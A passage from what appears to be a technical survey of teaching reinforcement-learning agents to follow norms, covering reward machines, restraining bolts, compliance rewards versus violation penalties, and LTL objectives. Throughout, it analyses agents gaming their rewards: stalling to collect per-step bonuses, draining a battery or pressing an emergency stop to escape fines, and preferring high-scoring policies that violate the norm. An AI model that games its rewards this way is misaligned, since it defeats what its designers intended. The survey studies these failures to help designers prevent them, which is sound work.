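Toro Icarte and colleagues compared the methods in four environments. The first was a small office grid with four tasks, such as delivering coffee or patrolling four locations, each to be done without breaking a decoration. Across 60 runs, CRM quickly learned optimal policies for all four tasks and was far ahead of Q-learning on the product. HRM learned faster than CRM at first but converged to worse policies. The second environment was a grid based on Minecraft, with ten tasks such as collecting wood and iron to build a bridge. Rewards were rarer there, and CRM's lead over plain Q-learning was much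 larger. Shaping helped both Q-learning and CRM in these two environments.

In the third environment, the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. Positions and speeds were continuous, so neural networks replaced the tables. CRM again found the best policies, but shaping made every method worse when one network had to learn all ten tasks.

The fourth environment was a simulated running robot with six joints. One task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, CRM averaged nine laps and HRM about six. HRM had learned to reach each point at full speed, so it overshot before turning, while CRM slowed down in advance. A standard algorithm on the product was still no better than random after 30 million steps. The other task was to reach a distant point, with a large reward only on arrival. HRM did best, arriving in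 fewer than 90 steps. CRM took 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable, since replaying a step for other machine states rarely produced any reward.

The additional updates take computing time, as these average training times show:

| Environment | Standard algorithm on the product | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
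| Coloured balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Running robot, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

The longer computation may be worthwhile when steps in the real environment are expensive or risky. However, these experiments measured average reward per step, and the reported results do not include how often the agents broke a decoration during training.

### Fairness and the limits of finite memory

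A reward machine can base rewards on any property of the history that a regular expression can describe. Like the automata in the previous section, it can't count without an upper bound.

In *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues describe two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B over four months. The first sends 20,000 a month to A for two months, then 20,000 a month to B for two months. The second sends 10,000 a month to each. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B has none after two months. Assessing fairness every month therefore requires taking past deliveries into account.

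They represent this with a status function, which assigns a number, such as the doses received so far, to each person or country after every history. A second function combines these numbers into a fairness score. They prove that a finite memory is enough to compute the status from the current state if and only if two conditions hold. The status function must have finitely many possible values, and the histories that lead to each value must form a regular language (a set that some regular expression describes). A running count with no upper limit fails the first condition.

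A fixed episode length makes the number of memory states finite, but it can still be very large. In one simulation by Alamdari and colleagues, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps and gives each to one of five customers, which allows 96,560,646 possible combinations of doughnut counts. They also tried smaller memories, for example one that resets all counts to zero whenever they are equal. Their learning algorithm, FairQCM, applies the replay idea from CRM to memory states. In the shop, it achieved higher fairness scores than the other learning methods, including a recurrent neural network that had to learn what to remember. It also did best in a lending simulation, where a bank had to divide loans evenly between two groups while making a profit of at least 10 percent.

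Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose to let the past fade instead. If uₜ is what a person receives at step t, the memory for that person is

Zₜ = γₚZₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

with γₚ below 1. However long the process runs, Z never exceeds the largest possible uₜ divided by 1 − γₚ. They tested this with ten recipients, two of whom consistently benefited more from the resources than the rest. An agent that remembered full totals learned fair policies for episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent without any memory, while agents with fading memories still learned to share fairly.

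But fading also changes the norm. With γₚ = 0.99, a benefit counts half as much after 69 steps. Kumar and Yeoh defend fading with research on how people judge past events, and with an example in which Alice is the only recipient for ten rounds before Bob arrives. If the totals didn't fade, Bob would then receive nearly everything until he caught up, which seems unfair to Alice. Fading is harder to defend for a debt, because a robot's obligation to return a borrowed tool doesn't weaken with time.

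### Counters and stacks

The alternative is to give the machine more memory. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. A transition can depend on whether a counter is at zero, and can raise or lower a counter by a fixed amount. This is enough for a workshop with an unlimited stock of identical tools. The counter goes up when the robot borrows a tool and down when it returns one, and the robot pays the fine if the counter is above zero at closing. With two or more counters, the machine can in principle carry out any computation.

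*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the reward machine. A stack is a list in which the machine can read, add or remove items only at the top. In the paper's main example, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and leave by retracing its path. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in and removes it on the way out.

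In both cases the agent has far more states to learn about. With four directions and paths of up to 20 moves, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore give the policy only the top few items. In the maze, the top item alone determines the next move, so the policy needs to distinguish only five cases: the four directions and an empty stack. An agent trained this way succeeded in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. An agent that saw the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest maze, as did one trained by Q-learning with a counter machine.

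The top of the stack doesn't always give the robot enough information. If the robot owes several tools and each return takes an hour, it has to know how many it owes to decide when to stop working. According to Varricchione and colleagues, the restriction is harmless if histories that give the restricted policy the same input also have the same value and the same best actions. Checking this requires first solving the full problem with a limit on the size of the stack.

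### Inferring a machine from data

If nobody has written the machine down, the agent has to infer it from experience, usually by looking for the smallest machine consistent with the data.

Hyde and Santos start from conflicts, where the same step earned different rewards on different occasions. In the workshop, waiting in the charging room at hour eight earns 0 on one day and −10 on another. Their method uses integer programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find a reward machine that removes all such conflicts. It starts with two machine states and adds more only if necessary. Among machines of the same size, it chooses the one with the fewest transitions between different states. It needs no labelling function because it infers which steps change the machine state. It can also use earlier rewards to help predict later ones.

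The smallest consistent machine can still encode the wrong norm. A machine that fines the robot for waiting in the tool store at hour six would fit both days in the workshop table with a single transition, but it would also fine a robot that had borrowed nothing. A third day, on which the robot borrows nothing, waits there at hour six and pays no fine, would rule this machine out.

If rewards are random, for example because a supervisor sets the fine anywhere between 8 and 12, an ordinary inference method may find no consistent machine, or it may add states to account for the variation. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025; conference version 2022) lets each transition output a probability distribution instead of a number. Its algorithm must be given the maximum distance between a reward and the middle of its range, which is 2 for this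 fine. When an observed reward is further than that from the machine's prediction, the algorithm first tries to adjust the predicted rewards. If this fails, it searches for a new machine, beginning with a single state.

They prove that the algorithm eventually finds a machine with the correct average rewards, which is enough for an optimal policy because the policy depends only on averages. The proof assumes that the noise does not hide the difference between two rewards. The algorithm could not, for example, reliably tell a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 from one between 0 and 1. In two simulations with noisy rewards, about mining and farming, the algorithm learned the optimal policy, while an earlier method that did not account for noise ran out of time. Without noise, the methods did equally well.

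Labels can be unreliable too. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) infer reward machines from uncertain labels during training, and their agents do about as well as agents with hand-written machines.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer a reward machine by observing an expert, without using rewards or labels. They look for pairs of histories that end in the same environment state but are followed by different behaviour. The two histories must have led to different machine states, since otherwise the expert would have acted the same way. A logic solver then finds a machine and a labelling function for which the two histories in every such pair lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues prove that all the information needed is contained in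 histories no longer than the number of environment states times the square of the largest number of machine states allowed.

They tested this on grids of 4 × 4 cells. In one task, the expert patrolled four areas in a fixed order. Using all histories of up to nine steps, the method recovered the correct machine and labels, apart from their names, but had to store 414 million pairs in about 25 gigabytes. A second version selects the pairs that would rule out the most remaining candidates. It needed only 292,000 pairs and half the time, and it recovered the correct answer in 96.6 percent of 30 trials.

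The method requires the exact probability that the expert takes each action after each history, which in practice would have to be estimated from examples. It also uses only the sequence of environment states, which is not enough to recover the norm about the borrowed tool.

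## Should the agent be rewarded for complying or punished for violating?

An automaton records whether the agent has broken a norm, but the designer still has to decide whether to reward the agent while it complies or penalize it when it doesn't. Both options create the same incentive in the workshop, where every day lasts eight hours, but the incentives differ when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts.

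### The original restraining bolt

The first restraining bolt used rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues took the name from a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. In their setting, an agent learns a task and an authority wants it done in a certain way, and each has its own description of the world. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot's features are its position and the locations of items and people, and it earns a reward for each delivery. The authority wants every guest to receive exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to receive alcohol, so its labels depend on each guest's identity, age and previous servings. The robot has no access to these facts and receives only the current state of each automaton, plus an extra reward when the trace satisfies a formula.

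This separation lets a designer attach the same bolt to different agents, or different bolts to the same agent. The authority only has to know roughly how large the agent's ordinary rewards are to scale its own. The proof that the agent can learn an optimal policy this way assumes that the agent's own features and the automaton states are enough to predict the next labels. The guests in the experiment sat in fixed places, but if different guests sat at the tables every night, a robot that could not perceive age could not learn where it may serve beer.

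| Setting | Specification added by the bolt | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout (a game of hitting bricks with a ball), paddle moves and fires | finish the columns of bricks from left to right | 5 minutes |
| Breakout, paddle only moves | the same | 1 hour |
| Robot on a 5 × 7 grid, moves in any direction | visit two cells of each colour, with the colours in a fixed order | 3 minutes |
| Robot on the same grid, has to turn before moving | visit all three cells of each colour, in the same order | 1 hour |
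| Party with two guests | one drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes |

The agents learned to satisfy the specification in every setting, but De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limits so that training would always find such a policy. The results therefore do not measure how reliable the method is. The researchers also do not guarantee that a trained agent will comply, since an authority can ask for things the agent cannot do.

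Most of these specifications describe something to accomplish, and the software ended an episode as soon as the formula was satisfied or could no longer be satisfied, so the agent could not collect the same reward repeatedly. By contrast, the formula for a ban on cutting wood is true from the first step, and the agent would learn nothing if the episode ended there.

### How rewards for compliance cause stalling

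Many norms are conditional, and in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account by two of the researchers involved, gives the example of a car that must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. A car that receives a reward whenever this rule is satisfied also receives it when there are no pedestrians, so it can collect more reward by prolonging the drive than by reaching its destination.

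Neufeld and colleagues observed this in their 2024 experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles. They also worked through a small case by hand. A merchant starts in a dangerous area, where bandits attack it. If it fights its way out, it can mine ore from a rock at step 2, cut wood from a tree at step 4, and reach the market at step 10. It earns 50 points for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it sells. It can also try to escape, but this always fails, and after 15 attempts it loses 50 points.

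The norm forbids cutting wood, so its compliance specification is □(tree → ¬extract). The merchant earns a reward r for every step at which it complies, which includes every step at which it is nowhere near a tree. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies:

- **Comply:** 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)
- **Take the wood:** 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴
- **Stall:** r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

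The merchant prefers complying to taking the wood if the first total is larger than the second. Most terms cancel, which leaves

rγ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰, or r > 50 + 100γ⁶.

With γ = 0.9, the reward must be more than 103.14. The merchant prefers complying to stalling if

r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵.

The left side is the reward for the five extra steps of stalling. With γ = 0.9, the condition becomes r < 59.99. No value of r is both above 103.14 and below 59.99, so the merchant will either take the wood or stall, whatever reward the designer chooses.

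The upper limit on r is lower still if the merchant can stall before doing its job. Suppose it tries to escape once before it fights. Its earnings from ore, worth 75.37 in total, then arrive one step later and lose 10 percent of their value, or 7.54. In exchange, it collects r once more, discounted by γ¹⁰ = 0.349. Stalling for one step therefore increases its discounted return if r exceeds about 21.6.

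The calculation can be challenged because the policy that takes the wood loses r for only one step, although a formula that begins with □ stays false once it has failed. On a strict reading, the breach would forfeit the rewards for all six steps from step 4 to step 9, and the minimum reward for compliance would fall from 103.14 to about 22.0. That is still above 21.6, so still no reward would work.

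Changing the discount factor can help. With γ = 0.8, the calculation with single-step losses allows any reward between 76.2 and 79.6, even if the merchant can stall and then finish. Neufeld and colleagues reply that the designer may already have tuned γ to the main task. The range is also so narrow that a small change in the price of ore would eliminate it.

### Penalties as rewards without a survival bonus

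Neufeld and colleagues therefore punished violations instead of rewarding compliance. A normative restraining bolt specifies what counts as a violation and attaches penalties, so the agent loses r each time it breaks the norm. The idea follows the philosopher Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 proposed defining an obligation as something whose neglect necessarily brings a sanction.

In the merchant's case, the totals become:

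- **Comply:** 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰
- **Take the wood:** 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ − rγ⁴
- **Stall:** −50γ¹⁵

As before, the penalty must exceed 103.14 for complying to be worth more than taking the wood. But complying is now worth 75.37 and stalling −10.29, however large the penalty is, so any penalty above 103.14 works. The table gives the totals for γ = 0.9.

| Incentive | Comply | Take the wood | Stall | Best of the three |
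|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 50 per compliant step | 401 | 436 | 387 | take the wood |
| Reward of 80 per compliant step | 596 | 612 | 625 | stall |
| Reward of 110 per compliant step | 792 | 787 | 863 | stall |
| Penalty of 110 per violation | 75 | 71 | −10 | comply |

The reason is simple algebra. Let vₜ be 1 if the agent violates the norm at step t and 0 otherwise. A reward for compliance pays r(1 − vₜ), which equals r − rvₜ. Over an episode of T steps, this adds up to

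r(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) − r(v₀ + γv₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹vₜ₋₁),

where the last v is the one for step T − 1. The second part is exactly what a penalty of r would take away. The first part is a bonus for every step survived, and it depends only on the length of the episode. If all episodes have the same length, or none ever ends, the bonus is the same for every policy and makes no difference to which one is best. If the agent can lengthen the episode, the bonus pays it to do so.

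Designers sometimes add such a bonus deliberately. The imitation-learning paper *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that a positive reward at every step suits environments where the aim is to stay alive, but that when a task should be finished quickly, an agent can collect the reward without attempting it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calculates when this happens. The agent earns R for each step at which it does what an expert would do. Just before the final step, it can either finish and earn R, or alternate between wrong and right actions forever and earn R every second step. With a discount factor of γ, looping is worth γ/(1 − γ²) times as much as finishing, so it is the better choice whenever γ is above 0.618, and most designers use values much closer to 1.

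A designer who prefers rewards has ways to remove the bonus:

- **Pay once, at the end.** De Giacomo and colleagues allow for this with a special label, *Done*, that becomes true when an episode is over. If the merchant receives a single reward on finishing without a breach, any amount above 194.08 makes complying the best of the three policies, since stalling only delays the payment. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that a final reward of this kind favours earlier satisfaction if γ is below 1 and episodes can end early, and that γ = 1 removes this preference. But a single payment doesn't distinguish one breach from ten.
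- **Keep paying after the end.** The designer can add a final payment of r/(1 − γ), the value of complying forever, which is 10r when γ = 0.9. The total bonus is then r/(1 − γ) for every policy. This turns it into a case of potential-based shaping, the method from the previous section in which intermediate rewards cancel out. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but that no policy can raise its total by looping.

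Subtracting r at every step would also cancel the bonus. All three corrections require the designer to notice the problem, whereas punishing violations doesn't create it. Some later work still rewards compliance. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues wrote that a 2024 motion-planning method by Xiao, Li and Wang was open to the same "procrastination".

### Do penalties make an agent quit early?

Penalties might encourage an agent to end an episode, just as rewards can encourage it to prolong one. Jena and colleagues call this termination bias and found it in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ended as soon as it opened the blue door. In another, it had to cross a room with lava, and touching the lava ended the episode. Agents that received a negative reward at every step settled on poor policies, because failing quickly led to a smaller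 total penalty than succeeding more slowly. The same bias helped where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode. In the simplest environments, agents learned the task without any information from the expert, just because finishing it ended the penalties.

Unlike these rewards, a penalty for violations is zero at every step where the agent complies. An agent that can comply for the rest of the episode therefore has no reason to end it early to avoid norm penalties. For example, the merchant that obeys the ban on wood incurs no norm penalties as it walks all the way to the market.

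The worry is justified when the agent can't avoid further penalties. Suppose the workshop robot has borrowed the tool, so it must stay out of the loading bay until closing, but a trolley traps it in the bay for three hours. At a penalty of 10 per hour, it would lose 30. If pressing an emergency stop would end the day with a penalty of 15, the robot does better by pressing it. Penalizing every step has a similar effect and is common. For example, the main deep-learning baseline in *NormGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents pick up social norms, combines a penalty for violations with a penalty for every step and a reward for reaching the goal. The step penalty discourages stalling, but it can also make a quick failure more attractive.

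Deadlines give the robot another reason to end the episode early. The violation specification for the borrowed tool, ◇(borrow ∧ (¬return U closing)), can only become true if *closing* occurs. If the robot can end the episode at hour seven, say by draining its battery, *closing* never occurs and the robot avoids the fine of 10. This is worthwhile whenever the robot loses less than 10 in reward by ending early. Rewarding compliance leaves the same loophole, because the shortened day also satisfies the compliance specification. The designer can fix this by making *closing* true at the last step of every episode, however the episode ends.

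### Counting more than one violation

The state *violated* is a trap, since no transition leads out of it. In the product MDP, the penalty applies to every transition into a final state, including the one from *violated* to itself. If the process continues after a breach, the agent loses r at every remaining step, whatever it does. Further breaches add no penalty, so the agent has no reason to go back to complying. It also has a reason to end the episode, since only that will stop the penalties. Applying the penalty only on the first entry into *violated* would stop the repeated penalties, but further breaches would still go unpunished.

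Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each breach, with one rule for punctual and achievement norms and another for maintenance norms.

| Norm | State after a breach | What counts as a new violation |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual: no welding in the paint room | initial state | each further hour of welding there |
| Achievement: return the tool before closing | initial state (*nothing owed*) | another borrowing, followed by another missed closing |
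| Maintenance: after borrowing, stay out of the loading bay until closing | the state before the breach (*in force*) | each further hour in the bay before closing |

Maintenance norms need their own rule because the obligation continues after a breach. If the automaton returned to its initial state, *not in force*, the robot could take the penalty of 10 once and then stay in the loading bay for the rest of the day. Neufeld and colleagues compare their rule to Kasenberg and Scheutz's earlier proposal, in which an agent can suspend a norm for a time by accepting a penalty. In 2025 Neufeld and colleagues wrote both rules into the transition function of the product, which made the resets part of the decision process.

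The choice of reset also determines whether an obligation continues after its deadline, which a designer might not expect. Suppose one episode covers several days in the workshop, and the robot never returns the tool. The robot is penalized 10 at the first closing, and the automaton is then in the state *nothing owed*, so there is no penalty on later days even though the tool is still missing. Under the rule for maintenance norms, the automaton would go back to *tool owed* instead, and the robot would be penalized 10 at every closing as long as the tool was missing.

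The rule for maintenance norms also misses some violations. Suppose robots must stay out of the loading bay from the moment an alarm sounds until closing. If a robot is already in the bay when the alarm sounds, the trigger and the breach happen on the same step, and the automaton goes directly from *not in force* to *violated*. The reset then returns it to the state before the breach, which was *not in force*. The robot receives one penalty and can then stay in the bay without another, while a robot that enters an hour later is penalized for every hour. To fix this, the designer would have to reset the automaton to the state that the alarm alone would have produced.

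Finally, the number of violations can depend on the length of a step. An hour of forbidden welding is one violation if steps last an hour and 60 if they last a minute, whereas a missed deadline counts once in either case. A designer who changes the step length therefore has to adjust the penalties for punctual and maintenance norms.

### The merchant case studies

Neufeld and colleagues tested the normative version on a larger map with several trees and rocks, two dangerous areas on the main routes, and a market on the far side. When bandits attack, the merchant can fight, negotiate by giving up everything it carries, or try to escape, which fails. The merchant earns rewards for collecting resources and unloading them at the market, and loses points for unloading them anywhere else. Without norms, it learned to take the route with the most resources and fight the bandits on the way.

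They then trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms. They found the penalties by trial and error and reported the route the merchant learned in each case. The results show that suitable penalties exist for these norms on this map, but not how often training would succeed with other norms or maps.

The "pacifist" merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attack while it is in one, it must unload its goods. The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies because the agent has already broken another norm. Robohub gives a similar example from traffic rules, in which a driver must keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind, and must slow down to leave more room in front if the car behind gets too close.

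A single formula that requires both norms can't guide the merchant after the first breach. Once it has entered a dangerous area, the combined formula is false whether or not it unloads. The restraining bolt avoids this by giving each norm its own specification and penalty:

- ◇danger, with a penalty of 5
- ◇(danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload), with a penalty of 120.

The penalties differ so much because obeying the second norm means giving up valuable goods. In the experiment, the merchant had to pass through the first dangerous area, where it unloaded as required. It could then choose whether to enter the second area, and it avoided it even though the route through it offered more resources. Neufeld and colleagues note that without the resets, the merchant would not have avoided the second area, because it would have faced the same penalties either way.

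This case study doesn't test whether penalties prevent stalling, because Neufeld and colleagues set up the environment so that the merchant always moved towards the market. Without that setup, the merchant can stall. In their 2025 paper, with only the ban on dangerous areas in force, it circled near its home until time ran out, because every route to the market led through danger. It earned nothing by waiting, but the penalty for going outweighed the profit, and staying near home was the only way to comply fully.

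**A permission that cancels a penalty.** The "environmentally friendly" merchant must not cut wood, with the exception that it may do so if it isn't carrying any. Neufeld and colleagues express the exception as a formula with a positive reward:

- ◇(tree ∧ extract), with a penalty of 100
- ◇(tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood), with a reward of 100.

Whenever the second formula applies, the first does too, so the two amounts add up to zero. The merchant therefore can't gain from the permission itself, whereas it could gain from a reward for compliance. After training, it cut wood exactly once. If the reward were larger than the penalty, the permission would become an incentive to cut wood.

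The method treats a permission only as an exception to a ban, and it applies the exception literally. A merchant that cut wood, dropped it and cut more would stay within the rule, and only the points it loses for unloading away from the market discourage this.

**A deadline.** The "early" merchant must reach the market before sunset, counting from when it is at home. This is an achievement norm, with the violation specification

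◇(home ∧ (¬market U sundown))

and a penalty of 50. The merchant learned to take a shorter and less profitable route that brought it to the market in time. To do so, it had to connect a penalty at sunset with a choice of route much earlier in the day. A table of estimates can pass this information back step by step on a small map, but delayed penalties caused Neufeld and colleagues more trouble in 2026, when they trained neural networks on images from the game Pac-Man.

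## Does the highest-scoring policy obey a norm that never expires?

The merchant had to reach the market by sunset, so the designer could penalise a failure at that step. A hospital robot that must keep checking on a patient forever has no such deadline. In LTL this norm is □◇check, which means that at every step a check still lies ahead. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate or fulfil the norm, because the robot could always check later or stop checking, so there is no step at which the designer can penalise a violation. Designers therefore reward signs of compliance, but the highest-scoring policy may then satisfy the norm with probability zero.

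### Automata for infinite traces

A DFA accepts or rejects a trace based on the state in which it ends, so it cannot classify an infinite trace. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for □◇check needs two states, *checked* (accepting) and *waiting*. Every step with a check leads to *checked*, and every other step leads to *waiting*. The automaton accepts the trace of a robot that checks every ten steps forever and rejects the trace of a robot that checks a million times and then stops.

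This automaton is deterministic, but some norms have no deterministic Büchi automaton. One is ◇□¬ward, which requires the robot to eventually leave an isolation ward and never return. A deterministic automaton for this norm would have to reach an accepting state after the robot had stayed outside the ward for some time. The robot could then enter the ward for one step, stay outside until the automaton reached an accepting state again, and repeat this forever. The automaton would accept this trace even though the robot keeps returning to the ward.

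A Rabin automaton can express such norms deterministically. It has one or more pairs (B, G) of sets of states, and it accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, the run visits B only finitely often and G infinitely often. For the ward, B contains the state for being inside and G the state for being outside. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) uses Rabin automata for the norms of a cleaning robot, such as keeping all rooms clean and not injuring people.

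Much of the later work, including *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead. These are deterministic except for a jump, which the agent can choose when to make. In the product MDP, the jump is an extra action that changes only the automaton state. For the ward norm, jumping commits the robot to staying out from then on. The automaton then remains in an accepting state while the robot is outside, and another visit to the ward leads to a trap. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that an agent can't undo a wrong jump within an episode but can choose differently in the next one.

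Büchi automata with unrestricted choices do not work here because choosing well can require knowledge of future events, which an agent in a random environment doesn't have (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) calls Büchi automata that avoid this problem "good-for-MDP".

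If the robot has several patients, a generalised Büchi automaton can have one accepting set for each patient and require infinitely many visits to every set. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*, warn that a policy with one fixed action per product state may not meet this requirement. In a corridor between two wards, for example, the robot would always turn the same way unless the state showed which patient was next. Their method therefore adds to the state a record of the accepting sets that the robot still has to visit in the current round.

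### Where a run settles

Whether a run satisfies the norm depends on where it eventually settles. An end component is a set of product states, together with some of the actions available there, that let the agent stay in the set forever and get from any state in it to any other. Whatever the agent does, its run settles in an end component with probability 1. With a Büchi automaton, the component is accepting if it contains an accepting state, because the agent can then return to that state infinitely often. With a Rabin automaton, the component is accepting if, for at least one pair (G, B), it contains a state from G and none from B.

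The highest probability of satisfying the norm is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. If the transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can find these components and then use linear programming to find the best policy, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do. If no accepting component is reachable, every policy satisfies the norm with probability zero, so the method can't rank them.

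Suppose the hospital robot can do its job in two ways. It can stay at the bedside and check at every step, with a 10 percent chance per step that its battery fails permanently. Or it can go back and forth to its charger, which carries no risk but takes ten steps per round and allows one check per round. The charging round is an accepting end component, so a robot that keeps repeating it satisfies the norm with probability 1. Staying at the bedside is not, because every step can lead to a permanent breakdown. The chance of surviving n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which goes to zero, so a robot that stays violates the norm with probability 1.

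### How a reward for each check misleads

A learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and can't compute end components in advance. The obvious substitute is a reward of 1 at each accepting step. If both policies begin with a check, their expected totals are

- **Stay:** 1 + 0.9γ + (0.9γ)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9γ)
- **Recharge:** 1 + γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + … = 1/(1 − γ¹⁰).

| Discount factor γ | Stay | Recharge | Higher score |
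|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.54 | stay |
| 0.95 | 6.90 | 2.49 | stay |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 10.46 | recharge |
| 0.999 | 9.91 | 100.45 | recharge |

The robot that stays makes ten checks on average and then none, but it makes them early, when they count most. The ranking of the policies reverses when γ⁹ = 0.9, or γ ≈ 0.988. This threshold depends on the risk of battery failure. At a risk of 1 percent per step, γ would have to exceed 0.9989, and the threshold approaches 1 as the risk approaches zero. The designer would have to know the risk to choose a safe discount factor.

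When a policy takes its whole risk at once, raising γ doesn't help. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that the automaton is certain to accept every ten steps with one that has a 50 percent chance of being accepted at every step and a 50 percent chance of never being accepted. The certain policy earns a long-run average of 0.1 per step and the gamble 0.5, so the gamble scores higher for every discount factor close to 1. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) work out a similar case in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, where one policy is certain to be accepted every second step and the other is accepted at every step with probability α and otherwise never. The gamble scores higher whenever α(1 + γ) is above 1. With α = 0.9, this holds for any γ above about 0.11, and for any positive γ, it holds for some α below 1.

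Rewards based on a single pair of a Rabin automaton can also lead an agent to risk breaking a norm that it could satisfy for certain. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) credits Sadigh and colleagues with first proposing LTL as an objective for this kind of learning, in 2014. They rewarded the agent for visiting G and penalised it for visiting B, using one pair at a time. Hahn and colleagues found a counterexample with four rooms in a square. The robot starts in one corner, the opposite corner is forbidden, and the norm is to settle for good in either of the other two. The action "go" leads to one of the two neighbouring rooms at random, and "rest" keeps the robot where it is. Going once and then resting satisfies the norm for certain. But the automaton has a separate pair for each permitted room, so an agent rewarded for only one of these rooms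 will leave the other, at the risk of entering the forbidden room. If both neighbours are equally likely, it satisfies the norm with a probability of two thirds.

### Rewards that track the probability of compliance

Hahn and colleagues replaced the reward per visit with a small probability, 1 − ζ, of moving to an added final state after each accepting step. The agent tries to maximise its probability of reaching that state. A policy with infinitely many accepting steps reaches it with certainty, however far apart the steps are, while a policy whose accepting steps eventually stop has only a finite number of chances. With ζ = 0.9, recharging reaches the final state with probability 1 and staying with probability 0.1/0.19 = 0.526. With ζ = 0.99, the probability for staying falls to 0.092, closer to the true value of zero.

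Above some threshold for ζ, every policy that maximises the chance of reaching the final state provably also maximises the probability of satisfying the norm. If some policy can satisfy the norm with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works. Otherwise the threshold depends on the environment. Suppose the robot can't recharge, and its only alternative to staying at the bedside is an untested power supply that has a 50 percent chance of working forever and otherwise fails before the first check. With ζ = 0.9, staying at the bedside scores 0.526 and the untested supply scores 0.5, even though staying satisfies the norm with probability zero. The untested supply scores higher only if ζ is above 0.909.

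A high ζ can matter even where the theorem allows any value. In one experiment by Hahn and colleagues, one action led through a chain of accepting steps to a dead end, and another led to an accepting component with no accepting steps on the way. For low ζ, Q-learning rated the two actions as equally good after 20,000 episodes, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and satisfied the objective half the time. At higher values, the policy chose the action that led to the accepting component.

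Voloshin and colleagues keep the reward of 1 per accepting step but apply the discount factor only at those steps, so the time between checks costs nothing. They call this eventual discounting. Recharging now scores 1/(1 − γ), which is above the 1/(1 − 0.9γ) for staying at every γ. Multiplied by 1 − γ, these scores equal the chances of reaching Hahn's final state with ζ = γ, so the two methods rank policies identically. Voloshin and colleagues also bound the error for any given γ. The policy with the highest score falls short of the best achievable probability of satisfaction by at most

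2 log(1/γ) × m,

where m is the largest expected number of accepting steps, over all policies, on runs that violate the norm. If m is 10, a discount factor of 0.9975 keeps the loss to about 5 percentage points. But m depends on the unknown environment, and it can be infinite if policies can postpone failure for as long as they like.

Bozkurt and colleagues found that leaving the other steps undiscounted causes a problem for Q-learning. In a loop without rewards, it then updates each estimate towards another estimate with no discount. If all estimates start at 1, they stay at 1, and a robot with a dead battery appears to do as well as one on its rounds. They therefore use two discount factors below 1. An accepting step has reward 1 − γ_B and discount factor γ_B, while all other steps have reward 0 and a discount factor γ much closer to 1. As both factors approach 1, with 1 − γ shrinking faster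 than 1 − γ_B, each policy's score approaches its probability of satisfying the norm. With their settings, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, staying scores 0.092 and recharging scores 0.991.

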